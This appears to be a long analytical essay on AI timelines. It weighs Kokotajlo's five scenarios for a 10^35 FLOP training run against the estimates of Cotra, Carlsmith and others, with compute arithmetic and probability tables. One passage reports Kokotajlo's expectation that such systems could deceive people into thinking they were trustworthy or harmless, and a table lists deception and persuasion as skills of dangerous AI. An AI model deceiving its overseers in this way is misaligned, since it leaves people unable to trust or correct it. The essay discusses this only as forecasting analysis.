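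The Fugaku simulation also shows how much Neuromorph's budget depends on the model of the neuron. Fugaku can perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. If it had run at full speed for all 32 seconds, each neuron would have used 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per simulated second, a million times Kokotajlo's figure. The real number is probably lower, because simulations like this spend much of their time moving data. At the low end, Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy estimates how much computation would be enough to match what the brain can do, without necessarily imitating its neurons. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and a commenter on Helm-Burger's post cites the report for a figure of about 10^15 FLOP per second, give or take a few orders of magnitude.

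| Level of detail | FLOP for one human brain-year | Brain-years for 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the brain's abilities, at 10^15 FLOP per second | 3 × 10^22 | 3 trillion |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, as in Neuromorph | 3 × 10^24 | 30 billion |
| Neurons as in the Fugaku simulation, at full machine speed | 4 × 10^30 | 26,000 |

With neurons as detailed as those simulated on Fugaku, the researchers could run only about 160 generations of 160 brains, far too few to discover a learning rule and the missing wiring by trial and error. They would have to use simpler neurons for most of the search and hope that the simpler ones preserve whatever makes a brain intelligent.

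## Whether describing a system shows that it would transform the world

A reader could accept every number in Kokotajlo's five scenarios and still answer no to Question Two, because a 10^35 FLOP training run might produce a system that plays games superbly but has little effect on the rest of the world.

### Inputs and outcomes

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had expected larger language models to disappoint, praised the post in his review for reversing the usual question. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, a round-up by the LessWrong administrator Raemon, reprints much of that review. But nostalgebraist also argued that the examples "describe inputs, not outcomes", so readers have to supply the conclusion that something amazing comes out. He thought Skunkworks could be replaced with a single sentence saying that more compute would presumably be useful for engineering simulations.

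He also said that little would be lost if a one-line list replaced all five examples. That is too harsh, because Kokotajlo's numbers allowed a commenter to correct the budget of Amp(GPT-7) and Shah to apply Neuromorph's method to a worm. Describing a design's inputs can reveal that it won't work, but can't show that it would be powerful if it did.

Nostalgebraist tested how much the numbers mean by shrinking Amp(GPT-7) to GPT-3's budget. His version has about 1,600 bureaucracies and 1,600 generations, where Kokotajlo has 50,000 of each. Each bureaucracy makes 10,000 calls, which he equates with a day of thought. The 10,000 is probably a slip, since a day has 86,400 seconds and he writes 10^5 later in the same review. With 10^5 calls, and counting as Kokotajlo did, the search fits the budget:

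1,600 × 1,600 × 10^5 × (1.75 × 10^11) × 6 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is slightly less than GPT-3's training compute. With 10,000 calls, the search would use less than a tenth of that compute. The corrections to Kokotajlo's budget apply here too. At two operations per parameter and 1,000 tokens per call, GPT-3's budget is enough for only about 95 bureaucracies over 95 generations, compared with 1,400 bureaucracies over 1,400 generations for GPT-7.

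Nostalgebraist then asked whether 1,600 steps are "not enough", and if so, for what. Part of the answer depends on how much information a search can gain. Choosing the best of 1,600 candidates yields at most 10.6 bits, so 1,600 generations yield at most 17,000 bits. With 50,000 candidates and 50,000 generations, the limit is 780,000 bits. English text contains roughly one bit of information per letter, so the smaller search could determine about 3,000 words of instructions and the larger one about 130,000, the length of a long novel. The larger search could therefore find a much more elaborate organisation, but it might not be a much better one.

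Long searches also tend to bring diminishing returns. Richard Lenski's laboratory has been growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor since 1988. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations the bacteria were about 70% fitter than their ancestor, measured by how fast they grew in direct competition with it. The curve they fitted gives a gain of roughly 25% at generation 1,600, so about 31 times as many generations only tripled the gain. Bacteria are a poor model for bureaucracies of language models, but judging Amp(GPT-7) requires a similar curve of performance against steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds of improvement provide the start of such a curve for fixing software bugs.

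### The argument Kokotajlo left out

Kokotajlo accepted this criticism in a comment on *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, agreeing that the case for 10^35 FLOP needs a lot more than his five "intuition pumps". He considered Question Two his main contribution and the examples secondary. He told nostalgebraist that he had only described how the systems were trained and left the conclusions to the reader, partly because the post was already long.

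Kokotajlo had already sketched the missing argument in his exchange with Carlsmith. If the straight lines on the graphs continue to systems the size of OmegaStar and GPT-7, those systems will get impressive results on existing tests. Larger models had also begun to show abilities that the graphs don't measure, such as transfer learning, in which practice at one task improves performance at another, and few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. Kokotajlo expected these abilities to get stronger with scale and new ones to appear, so the systems should end up more broadly capable than the trends alone suggest. He admitted that he had never spelled out the argument to his own satisfaction and might be overrating it.

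GPT-3 provides some support. OpenAI gave models of several sizes a few worked examples of arithmetic and then new problems. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right about half the time, while the full version, with 13 times as many parameters, almost never missed one. But the loss fell smoothly from one size to the next, so nobody could have predicted from the loss curve that two-digit arithmetic would become reliable at the full size.

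*Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* quotes a related criticism from Shimi, Collman and Perret, who wondered why Kokotajlo had chosen GPT-7 and not GPT-8 or GPT-9. They knew of no convincing argument that a later GPT would be good at a task on which GPT-3 had made no big advance, so they thought forecasters could expect large gains only on tasks where earlier models had already made them. They noted that Kokotajlo relied on such tasks but didn't make this explicit enough for readers to judge the argument.

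This restriction turned out to be too strict for mathematics, where Minerva soon did far better than GPT-3's results had suggested. It is a bigger problem for the work that would make a system transformative, because in 2021 there was no trend line for running a company or carrying out a year of research. Carlsmith and Kokotajlo both expected human-level text prediction and superhuman scores on multiple-choice tests, but disagreed about whether these would lead to APS-AI. Kokotajlo's sketch links compute to test scores, but it needs another step to show that systems with those scores would transform the economy.

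### What OmegaStar's training would reward

Zach Stein-Perlman considered Kokotajlo's approach the best available way to forecast timelines, but asked him about that step. Stein-Perlman could believe that impressive systems would exist, but didn't understand how something like OmegaStar or GPT-7 would transform the world. He asked partly because the mechanism affects other estimates, such as whether a bureaucracy of language models with only 10^30 FLOP would be enough.

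Kokotajlo answered that both systems would probably be APS-AI. He expected them to be able to deceive people into thinking they were trustworthy, or incapable of anything dangerous. He also expected that once companies had deployed them and their variants widely, they would automate "a significant fraction of the economy" and speed up AI research. Stein-Perlman replied that he didn't really disagree but would struggle to tell a story in which OmegaStar did any of this. He was unsure how agent-like and capable it would be, and what actions it could take. Kokotajlo agreed that writing such a story would be valuable but said he hadn't made it a priority.

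Instead he suggested four questions for working it out:

- Which skills would together make a system APS-AI? He mentions agency, reasoning and awareness of its own situation, and perhaps persuasion, deception and hacking.
- Would getting better at these skills raise the system's score in training?
- Is the network large enough to learn them?
- Does training last long enough that it probably would?

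OmegaStar's size is the easiest to judge. It has about as many parameters as a brain has synapses, so it is large enough if the two are comparable. The length of training also looks adequate, at least for conversation. If a billion people each talked to OmegaStar for ten minutes a day, they would provide 2.2 × 10^14 seconds of conversation in a year, slightly more than its total playing time. If each second took as much compute to train on as a second of StarCraft, this would take 3.5 × 10^34 FLOP, half of the compute left over after the games.

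What the training rewards is a harder matter.

| Skill | Where training rewards it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Strategy games that take many hours | Projects that last months |
| Learning new things quickly | The first hours of each game | Any need for speed during the next 200 years of practice |
| Knowledge of the world and of its own situation | Predicting internet text | A reward for acting on this knowledge |
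| Persuasion | Conversations scored by how engaged people are | A difference between convincing people and entertaining them |
| Programming and AI research | Predicting code, and a few games about programming | Real experiments with uncertain results |

The gap in quick learning is probably the most serious. Cotra expected a transformative model to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, but OmegaStar has 200 years for each game and could master them one by one. To reward quick learning, its makers could score only its first five hours on each new game, but 30,000 games would then provide just 17 of the six million years of play that Kokotajlo budgets for. They would need a program that keeps inventing new games, as XLand does, and its games would need to be much more varied than XLand's.

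OmegaStar's training rewards most of the ingredients of APS-AI, but usually in separate activities. For example, a strategy game rewards planning and text prediction rewards knowledge of real companies, but neither requires both. Kokotajlo hopes that a very large network would combine the two. His four questions make that hope easier to examine and suggest an easy improvement, which is to add tasks that require several of the skills at once.

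### From a capable system to a different economy

If OmegaStar does learn these skills, its makers could easily run enough copies. Training it on one second of StarCraft takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, and running it for a second should take less. Even if running it took as much compute as training it, another 10^35 FLOP would be enough for 6 × 10^14 seconds of work, as much as nearly 90 million full-time workers do in a year. In the fairy's world, many companies could afford this.

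How much of the economy AI systems automate matters more than Kokotajlo's short answer suggests. Suppose AI does half of all tasks at no cost, people still have to do the other half, and every product needs both in fixed proportions. Moving all the workers to the remaining tasks would at most double output. If this took ten years, annual growth would rise by about 7 percentage points. That would be a huge change, but far short of TAI as Cotra defines it, which requires output to double four times in ten years. For output to grow 16-fold, AI would have to do about 94% of all tasks.

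This calculation is pessimistic, because people can switch to products that need less human work. It also leaves out the faster progress that Kokotajlo expects in AI research. OmegaStar could be transformative even if it automates only a modest share of the economy, provided it helps build a successor that automates the rest. But the same limit applies within research. If OmegaStar does half of a research team's work and people do the other half, the team works at most twice as fast. Question Two's deadline at the end of 2020 also leaves little time for successors.

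### Would the same reasoning have misled earlier forecasters?

Carlsmith suspected that much of the argument's force comes from a feeling that a trillion times more compute is an enormous amount. He wanted to see the same exercise done for earlier eras, without hindsight, with a probability for each millionfold increase in the largest training run. He allowed that it might give reasonable answers. Kokotajlo replied that a trillion doesn't feel like anything to him, which is why he described what people could do with that much compute.

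He gave three reasons why the method would not have led earlier forecasters astray:

- They had no scaling trends to extend. If somebody had described Amp(GPT-7) to the leading experts of 2010, they would have doubted that it could write grammatical English.
- Before the 2010s, the compute used for training grew slowly. Forecasters would have expected to gain one or two orders of magnitude per decade, so even a confident answer about twelve would not have implied that TAI was near.
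- In the 2020s, training runs and networks were due to reach sizes comparable to the human brain.

He did think that a very well-informed person could have started to get short timelines from the method in 2015.

The year 2012 is a good test because deep learning had just had its first famous success. AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won that year's main contest for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of 15% against 26% for the runner-up. It had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so the fairy would have raised the largest run to 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

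A forecaster in 2012 might have started by imagining AlexNet made a million times larger and trained on a million times as many photographs. Labelling those 1.2 trillion photographs at one per second would take one person 38,000 years. The resulting network would presumably recognise almost anything in a picture, but the forecaster would have struggled to explain why that should transform the economy. Neural networks that generated text at the time produced plausible phrases but soon became incoherent, and DeepMind had not yet published its first system for Atari games. Skunkworks and Neuromorph would have sounded much as they did in 2021. Anyone who gave a 90% chance in 2012 would have been relying on the size of the number or on comparisons with the brain.

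Two of Kokotajlo's three reasons don't help much here. Slow growth in compute affects the date of TAI but not the answer to Question Two. The expectation of slow growth was also wrong, since GPT-3 used more than 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet did eight years earlier. A forecaster who avoided a false alarm because of this mistake would have been lucky. Brain size doesn't distinguish 2012 from 2020 either, because a trillionfold increase from AlexNet already passes through the range of 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP that Kokotajlo finds special.

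It does rule out much earlier dates. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to tell simple patterns apart. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 7 × 10^5 operations. A trillion times more is 7 × 10^17, close to what AlexNet used. So the field has already been through one trillionfold increase in training compute, along with half a century of new ideas, and the result was a program that labels photographs.

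The difference between 2012 and 2020 is therefore the evidence from scaling. AlexNet's creators wrote that faster processors and larger datasets should improve their results, but they had no curve to show how fast. By 2020, OpenAI had measured one for language models over many orders of magnitude. If that evidence does little to show whether a system would be transformative, as Carlsmith suspected, a confident answer in 2021 had a weaker basis than it seemed to.

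We can also partly score the test. Suppose somebody in 2012 gave an 80% chance that a trillionfold increase would be enough, including 40% that a millionfold one would be. GPT-3 came close to the millionfold mark and did not transform the economy, even with eight years of new ideas. Removing the 40% and rescaling the rest to sum to 100% leaves 40/60, or 67%, for the trillionfold increase. By 2025, the largest runs had reached about a billion times AlexNet's compute. Counting better algorithms, their effective compute was eleven to fifteen orders of magnitude above AlexNet's, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The world economy was still growing by about 3% a year. An answer of 90% in 2012 would thus have been premature, and quite possibly wrong.

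A trillionfold increase in compute is therefore no evidence by itself that a system would transform the world. The final amount of compute matters, as does what people know about the systems they are enlarging. The 90% figure could still be right for 10^35 FLOP, which is 200,000 times more than the fairy would have provided in 2012.

### Five scenarios and one probability

The way Kokotajlo presents his case could also raise a reader's estimate. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published support theory, which is about how people judge probabilities. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually gets a higher probability. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

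P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Their average estimate for natural causes was 58%. But when they judged the components separately, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes raised the estimate from 32% to 53%. Over 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so the added detail made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

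Kokotajlo's readers are in a similar position. He describes five ways in which 10^35 FLOP could be enough, but groups all the ways it could fall short under "none of these works". The experiment gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. If the scenarios raise the support for success by the same factor as natural causes, 73/58 or 1.26, a reader who started with equal support for success and failure would go from 50% to 56%. With the factor for unnatural causes, 53/32 or 1.66, the reader would go to 62%. Getting to 90% would take a ninefold increase in support, so an effect of this size could explain part of the gap between Cotra and Kokotajlo but nowhere near all of it.

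The students, however, estimated the parts separately, while Kokotajlo's readers give one probability after reading the whole list, and the effect tends to be weaker in that case. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual examples of an event can even lower its judged probability, apparently because people then think about the weak examples and forget the strong ones. A reader who remembers mainly Skunkworks might finish the post less convinced than before.

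The students already knew that cancer is a natural cause of death, so splitting up the category told them nothing new. But someone who had never thought of rerunning evolution does learn something from Crystal Nights, and has a good reason to raise their estimate. Kokotajlo asks his readers to stop before his list and spend five minutes thinking of their own answers to Question One. If they also write down a probability then, they can check later whether any increase came from a design they had missed or only from more detail about one they had already counted.

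A fairer comparison would describe failure in as much detail as success. A scenario might follow a team that trains OmegaStar, finds that it has mastered 30,000 games separately, and spends the rest of the budget trying to make it learn an ordinary office job. Kokotajlo's probability fell after he listed some ways the compute might not be enough. He told nostalgebraist that he would like to read a post arguing that his designs would be transformative, but might prefer one explaining why none of the five would work, since he would learn something he didn't already believe.

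## How probable it is that 10^35 FLOP would be enough

When Kokotajlo published the thought experiment, he answered Question Two with 90%. He would have said 99% based on the scenarios alone, because he couldn't think of a remotely plausible way for all five designs to fail, but he lowered his answer to allow for mistakes, things he had missed and the people who disagreed with him. After writing out some ways the compute could fall short, he moved to 80%. Cotra's 2020 distribution implies about 50%, and Carlsmith arrived at about 65%.

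| Forecaster | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, from the scenarios alone | 99% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo, allowing for error and disagreement | 90% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo, after listing ways to fail | 80% | 20% |
| Carlsmith, for APS-AI | 65% | 35% |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 50% | about 50% |

The differences look larger in the last column, where Cotra's figure is fifty times Kokotajlo's first one. Carlsmith's answer is about APS-AI, which makes it an answer to a slightly different question, but Kokotajlo treated it as a competing estimate. He said 65% wasn't crazy and found it fascinating how much such a small difference could change a forecast.

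Kokotajlo also polled readers of his post on what they concluded from the scenarios alone. He had expected many answers of 10% or 20% and even more around 50%, but reported that everyone agreed with him. This is weak evidence that he was right. The respondents were volunteers on a forum whose members had long been interested in AI risk, and they reached the poll just after reading his estimates of 90% and 99%. He had told them to ignore unknown unknowns and disagreement among peers, so their answers are comparable to his 99%, not his 90%. Some sceptics also kept quiet. Shah told him he had similar doubts about the designs other than Neuromorph, but hadn't thought "I'm not really compelled by this" was a constructive comment. Kokotajlo later talked to at least a few people whose answers were below 80%.

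### How Carlsmith got to 65%

Carlsmith took the routes in order and asked how likely each was to work if the ones before it had failed:

35% + (40% × 65%) + (10% × 39%) = 35% + 26% + 4% = 65%

The 35% is for networks like GPT-7, which learn from text, images and video with immediate feedback and then get some further training. Carlsmith considered this route and OmegaStar the most plausible and the easiest to ground in numbers. He gave OmegaStar a 40% chance if the first route failed, and noted that such a failure would itself count against scaling up 2020 methods. He gave everything else, including designs nobody had thought of, 10% of the remaining probability.

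He said he was making the numbers up as he went along, and noticed that they would push his own timelines earlier. He thought this counted in favour of Kokotajlo's argument, but it also made him wonder whether the exercise was distorting his judgement.

Changing one input can move the total a long way. If Carlsmith lowered OmegaStar's 40% to 15%, his total would fall to Cotra's 50%. To reach 90% by changing only one of the first two numbers, he would have to raise it above 80%. He could also raise the last number, the chance that the other designs work after both large networks have failed. If he raised it to 70%, which is about what Kokotajlo gives, the total would be 88%.

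### Which designs would fail together

Kokotajlo gave each design more than a 50% chance of success. If each had a 60% chance and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99%, which was his first impression. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be only 60%. The true figure is somewhere in between, depending on how much the designs have in common.

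| Shared requirement | Designs that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Large networks keep improving as they grow | OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), and Crystal Nights if it starts from OmegaStar |
| Skills from short tasks carry over to long ones | OmegaStar and GPT-7's initial training |
| A program can score success quickly and without being fooled | All five |
| A simulated world teaches skills that work in the real one | OmegaStar, Crystal Nights, Neuromorph and most of Amp(GPT-7)'s search |

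The third requirement is easy to overlook because it takes a different form in each design. OmegaStar needs a reward for every game, Crystal Nights needs a puzzle that only an intelligent creature can solve, and Skunkworks needs a simulation without errors that a search could exploit. If it is generally hard to measure what people actually want from a system, that would hurt all of these projects.

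Carlsmith also expected Neuromorph to work almost only where other neural networks did. To see what such overlaps do to the total, treat OmegaStar, Amp(GPT-7) and Neuromorph as a single bet with a 60% chance, and give Crystal Nights and Skunkworks independent chances of 30% and 10%. These are invented numbers, but they are not especially pessimistic. The probability that something works is then

1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 75%

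Kokotajlo remarked that all five research programmes seemed likely to succeed. Unless their weaknesses are largely unrelated, this supports a probability much lower than 99% that 10^35 FLOP would be enough.

### Kokotajlo's list of ways to fall short

In a later comment, Kokotajlo went through the reasons people had given him for lower answers and put a probability on each.

He gave a 20% chance that the scaling trend levels off within six orders of magnitude, and an 80% chance that Amp(GPT-7) would fail if it did, which makes roughly a 15% chance of failure. He assumed that OmegaStar would fail in the same case. (At one point he writes Crystal Nights where he evidently means Amp(GPT-7).) He then gave a 30% chance that none of the other three designs would work either. Multiplying 15% by 30% gives a 4.5% chance that all five fail. He said he could fairly easily be persuaded to replace the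 15% with 40%, which would still leave him about 85% confident that at least one would work.

Kokotajlo next considered Cotra's horizon lengths. Perhaps 10^35 FLOP would produce impressive chatbots, but transformative work would require training on tasks that last months, which takes more compute. He gave this a 10% probability. He thought it unlikely because the problem would have to be something like a general law of learning, affecting Amp(GPT-7)'s search and Crystal Nights as well as ordinary training.

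He reserved another 5% for unknown unknowns, including a shortage of data and some special ingredient that even simulated evolution couldn't find. He didn't count limits on factories and electricity, because they would delay TAI in the real world without changing the answer to Question Two.

Some people told Kokotajlo that 80% seemed right to them too, but that they would lower it to 50% because things usually turn out harder than they look. He kept his estimate at 80% because he suspected that the biases in the other direction, such as wanting to seem respectable and avoiding strange conclusions, were stronger. He also refused to defer to academic AI researchers, economists or financial markets, apart from a small, grudging adjustment to his dates.

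Two of his inputs look too optimistic. One is the 70% chance he gives that Crystal Nights, Skunkworks or Neuromorph would succeed if the large networks failed. Crystal Nights may need OmegaStar as its starting point, Skunkworks depends on physical experiments, and Neuromorph tends to become another search for neural networks. Carlsmith's 10% may be somewhat low, but it fits these problems much better than 70% does.

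The other is the 20% chance of levelling off. Kokotajlo chose six orders of magnitude because that range matters most for near-term dates, but GPT-7 uses over eleven orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. If the chance is 20% for each six orders of magnitude, it is 36% for twelve. The table shows how each change affects his total.

| Way to fall short | Kokotajlo's inputs | Other designs at 10% | Also 36% for levelling off |
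|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling levels off and no other design works | 4.5% | 14% | 26% |
| Transformative work needs long-horizon training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Unknown unknowns | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough** | **82%** | **74%** | **63%** |

The 63% is probably a little low, because a trend that levels off late may already have produced a transformative system. With these two changes, Kokotajlo's list leads to about 65% or 70%, close to Carlsmith's answer and well above Cotra's.

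The list also changed Kokotajlo's view by more than the drop from 90% to 80%. The 80% should be compared with his original 99%, because the 90% already included an allowance for error and for other people's opinions, while the 80% comes mostly from specific ways to fail. By that comparison, a few conversations raised his estimate of the risk of failure from 1% to about 20%. He came away more confident that he was basically right, because he now understood the opposing arguments and didn't find them strong. But someone who has just discovered that much risk by asking around should expect to find some more.

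### The case for staying near 50%

When Kokotajlo asked Shah why he doubted that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, Shah pointed to the reasoning in Cotra's report. People currently don't usually design things much better than evolution does. The brain took an enormous amount of computation to evolve, and it seems as if reproducing it with 2020 technology could take over twelve orders of magnitude more computation than people were then using.

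Kokotajlo replied that these claims were either false, or true but irrelevant, depending on how he read them. In an earlier essay he had compared brains with birds. Copying a bird is extremely hard, but building a flying machine is much easier, and he thought the same would apply to machines that do useful intellectual work. Shah agreed with the point of the essay but saw no contradiction. Engineers can build an aeroplane without copying a bird, but that isn't evidence about how much computation it takes to find a design that thinks.

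Cotra gave Filan examples of how human designs compare with natural ones. Eyes are smaller than cameras, see more detail and take less energy to make. Solar panels turn more of the sunlight into usable energy than leaves do, but cost far more to manufacture. Evolution had billions of years to improve its designs, while engineers have had about a century to improve the camera. Cotra reasoned that if human designs were as good as evolution's, a transformative model could be a tenth the size of a brain, because it wouldn't have to do everything a person does. But human designs tend to be about a hundred times worse, so she settled on a model ten times larger than a brain.

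That factor of a hundred greatly affects her answer to Question Two. Without it, the model would run at 10^14 FLOP per second instead of 10^16 and have a hundred times fewer parameters. By her report's formula, training would take 100 × 100^0.8, or about 4,000, times less compute. The median of the long-horizon anchor would fall from 10^38 to 2.5 × 10^34 FLOP, below Kokotajlo's 10^35. A reader who agrees with Cotra about everything except the quality of human designs could therefore reach an answer much closer to Kokotajlo's than to hers.

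Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because neural networks have always needed more practice than people do to learn the same task. This is a good reason to doubt that 10^24 FLOP, the computation one person's brain does while growing up, would be enough, but a weaker reason to doubt 10^35, which is a hundred billion times as much. The remaining doubt is whether anyone could find a learning method as good as a child's, since evolution took far more than 10^35 FLOP to produce that one.

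Cotra also expected horizons to keep getting longer. In 2015, systems for Atari games were trained with a horizon of roughly seven seconds. By 2020, the horizon for StarCraft and Dota, another strategy game, was five to ten minutes. She thought harder and more realistic tasks would naturally require even longer horizons, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the training compute of existing models would tend to underestimate the compute needed.

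Cotra's 50% may partly reflect concerns other than compute. Shah recalled in another discussion that she had put extra weight on long horizons and on evolution because she had a general sense that some problem would come up. He shared that sense but preferred to express it as a delay, because making a system reliable enough to use takes a lot of work. Question Two excludes most such delays, so Cotra's answer would have been higher if she had also expressed her concern as a delay, even with the same view of the world.

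The same discussion shows how two people can agree that scaling works and still answer Question Two differently. Shah was willing to say that the algorithms of 2020 would lead to TAI with good data, some engineering and "some obscene amount of compute". Kokotajlo had taken such statements to mean less than 10^35 FLOP, but Shah was including long-horizon training, which might take a thousand times more compute. Shah was not even sure that simulated animals with neural networks for brains would become transformative if their makers had as much compute as evolution.

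Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a more general reason for caution in *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation from 2023 in which Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their forecasts. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in thirty years and find that compute-based models had captured most of what mattered, which he considered high for such an uncertain subject. He thought it quite plausible that everyone was missing something important, even if any particular thing they could name was unlikely to be it. For example, he had first accepted the evolution anchor as a solid upper limit, and only later noticed that it didn't account for the selection effect on observers. The correction didn't matter in the end, but he hadn't known that in advance.

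Cotra answered that compute-based forecasting deserves more weight because it covers many different routes, from language models to simulated evolution. She argued that a person might reasonably have started at 50% but should have raised that estimate a lot after seeing how much more interesting AI became as compute grew. Erdil replied that he would expect AI to become more interesting with compute even if scaling never led to human-level systems.

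His 50% doesn't answer Question Two, because a consideration everyone has missed might only delay TAI, or might make it easier. But it is ten times Kokotajlo's 5% for unknown unknowns. That 5% also has to cover the shortage of text and video, which is a known and already serious problem for GPT-7. Something like 10% or 15% seems more reasonable, and would lower the totals in the table above by a few more points.

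Another participant asked Erdil whether he would change his mind if a system that had learned to play many kinds of games, but never a first-person shooter, became decent at one after about an hour of practice. Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards the questioner's view. OmegaStar's training hardly rewards learning a new kind of game this quickly.

### How Cotra's position changed

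In a 2021 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra named Kokotajlo as someone with shorter timelines than hers. She said that many people like him thought horizon length mattered less than she believed, or that an enlarged GPT-3 would be transformative even if it had learned only from immediate feedback. An intern at Open Philanthropy had made a version of her model that treated the enlarged GPT-3 as a separate hypothesis, which brought the median forward to 2040.

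They also extrapolated benchmark scores, which suggested that a model could reach human level with 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP per subjective second. The higher figure has the same effect as removing Cotra's penalty for human design. Cotra distrusted these extrapolations because, she said, researchers choose benchmarks that are difficult but within reach of current models, and make harder ones when models do well.

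By August 2022 Cotra had moved to a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Some of her reasons affect only the dates, such as her having underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Others lower her estimate of the compute required.

The most important change was that she lowered her bar for TAI. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help build ones that could do the rest. This also weakened her main reason for expecting long horizons. A model that does science in general might have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, but one that writes and tests machine learning code can train on huge amounts of existing code and get quick feedback.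 She still saw little sign that networks could learn as efficiently as people, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to.

She therefore gave considerable weight to scaled-up language models. Her old short-horizon anchor assumed an average of about 32 subjective seconds per data point. A language model uses about one second per data point, and this difference alone reduces the training compute required by a factor of about 30.

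Kokotajlo seems to have contributed to this change, since Cotra thanked him, Carl Shulman and others for discussing what short-horizon training could look like. But the reasons she gave for her new position were the lower bar and the kinds of data available for programming, not his five designs. She also mentioned a bias that applies to his method. She had spent most of her time imagining concrete worlds in which AI progressed quickly and hardly any imagining slower ones, and nearly all the criticism she heard was that her timelines were too long.

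Kokotajlo began the 2023 conversation by saying that his estimate of the compute requirement was centred a few orders of magnitude below hers, for two reasons. He trusted comparisons with the human brain less than she did, and less than he used to. He also thought that a lot of short-horizon training plus a little long-horizon training would work after a few years of tinkering. His example was 100 trillion data points of predicting the next moment and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each.

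At one second per short data point, the short data points and the long tasks each total 10^14 seconds, so adding the long tasks only doubles the compute. Giving all 100 trillion data points a horizon of a million seconds would instead multiply it by a million. Whether a few long tasks are enough therefore changes the compute needed by almost six orders of magnitude, half the number between GPT-3's training compute and Kokotajlo's 10^35 FLOP.

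Cotra replied that she now agreed with both of his points. In 2020 she had seen short-horizon language models plus some tinkering as one of several possibilities, but they had since become "the default" for her, which she called the biggest change in her updated timelines. Cotra and colleagues record that she counted Kokotajlo among a small group whose published views in 2020 had been more accurate than hers, both about how people would build TAI and how fast AI would advance. She added that this was a bit complicated because she had expected more powerful products by then.

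Their remaining disagreement was one of degree. She thought language models were still much worse than people at learning something new within a conversation, and that they behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She didn't think either problem would prevent TAI, but she thought both meant it would take more scale and work than Kokotajlo expected. He partly agreed. He had assumed that at least one laboratory would pursue the fastest route with enthusiasm, and now saw that tedious engineering and companies' reluctance to try could also slow progress.

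These changes clearly raise Cotra's probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, although she expressed them as dates and gave no new probability. If she moved only the long-horizon anchor's 15% to the short-horizon anchor, her 50% would rise to roughly 60%. The increase is less than 15 points because a little of that 15% was already below 10^35 FLOP. Treating language models as the default, with a lower bar for success, should raise her probability further, bringing it close to Carlsmith's 65% and perhaps to Kokotajlo's 80%.

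Kokotajlo's reasons for giving a high probability also changed. OmegaStar is the size of a human brain because that size was thought to matter, and in 2020 he was more inclined to think that a much smaller model would not be enough. By 2023 he had mostly dropped the comparison with brain size and was reasoning from what language models could already do. A defence of his 90% today would probably begin with those capabilities and leave out the comparison with honeybees.

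More recently, both have relied on measurements of working systems. Cotra now works at METR, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she argues from these task lengths and gives a 10% chance that AI will take over all of AI research by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo's forecasting group uses the same kind of measurement in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate programming at a leading AI company. Neither forecast requires an answer to Question Two.

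## How much probability belongs far below 10^35 FLOP

Nobody will be able to afford a training run of 10^35 FLOP any time soon. Shimi, Collman and Perret concluded in their 2021 review that the five scenarios give no reason to expect TAI before one is affordable. Kokotajlo replied that if twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would very likely be enough, then six are more likely to be enough than they would otherwise seem. Raemon, who had quoted the review in his round-up, later agreed that the review had described the argument unfairly.

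Shimi reread the post and found that he had misread an important word. Kokotajlo had written that the distribution should have most of its probability *by* 10^35 FLOP, and Shimi had read this as *at* 10^35. But he thought a version of his objection still held. The scenarios all use close to the full 10^35 FLOP, so he saw no reason why they should change anyone's mind about 10^29.

### Why 10^29 FLOP matters for dates

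In the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo said he was quite confident that if six more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough to build TAI with the ideas of 2020, TAI would arrive by 2030. He thought this was probably also true for eight.

Cotra's forecasts support him on +6. Between 2020 and 2030, the price of computation halves four times, so a dollar buys 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Spending on the largest run grows from $1 billion in 2025 to $5.7 billion. Algorithms become about ten times as efficient. The effective compute of the largest run in 2030 is then

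(1.6 × 10^18) × (5.7 × 10^9) × 10 = 9 × 10^28 FLOP

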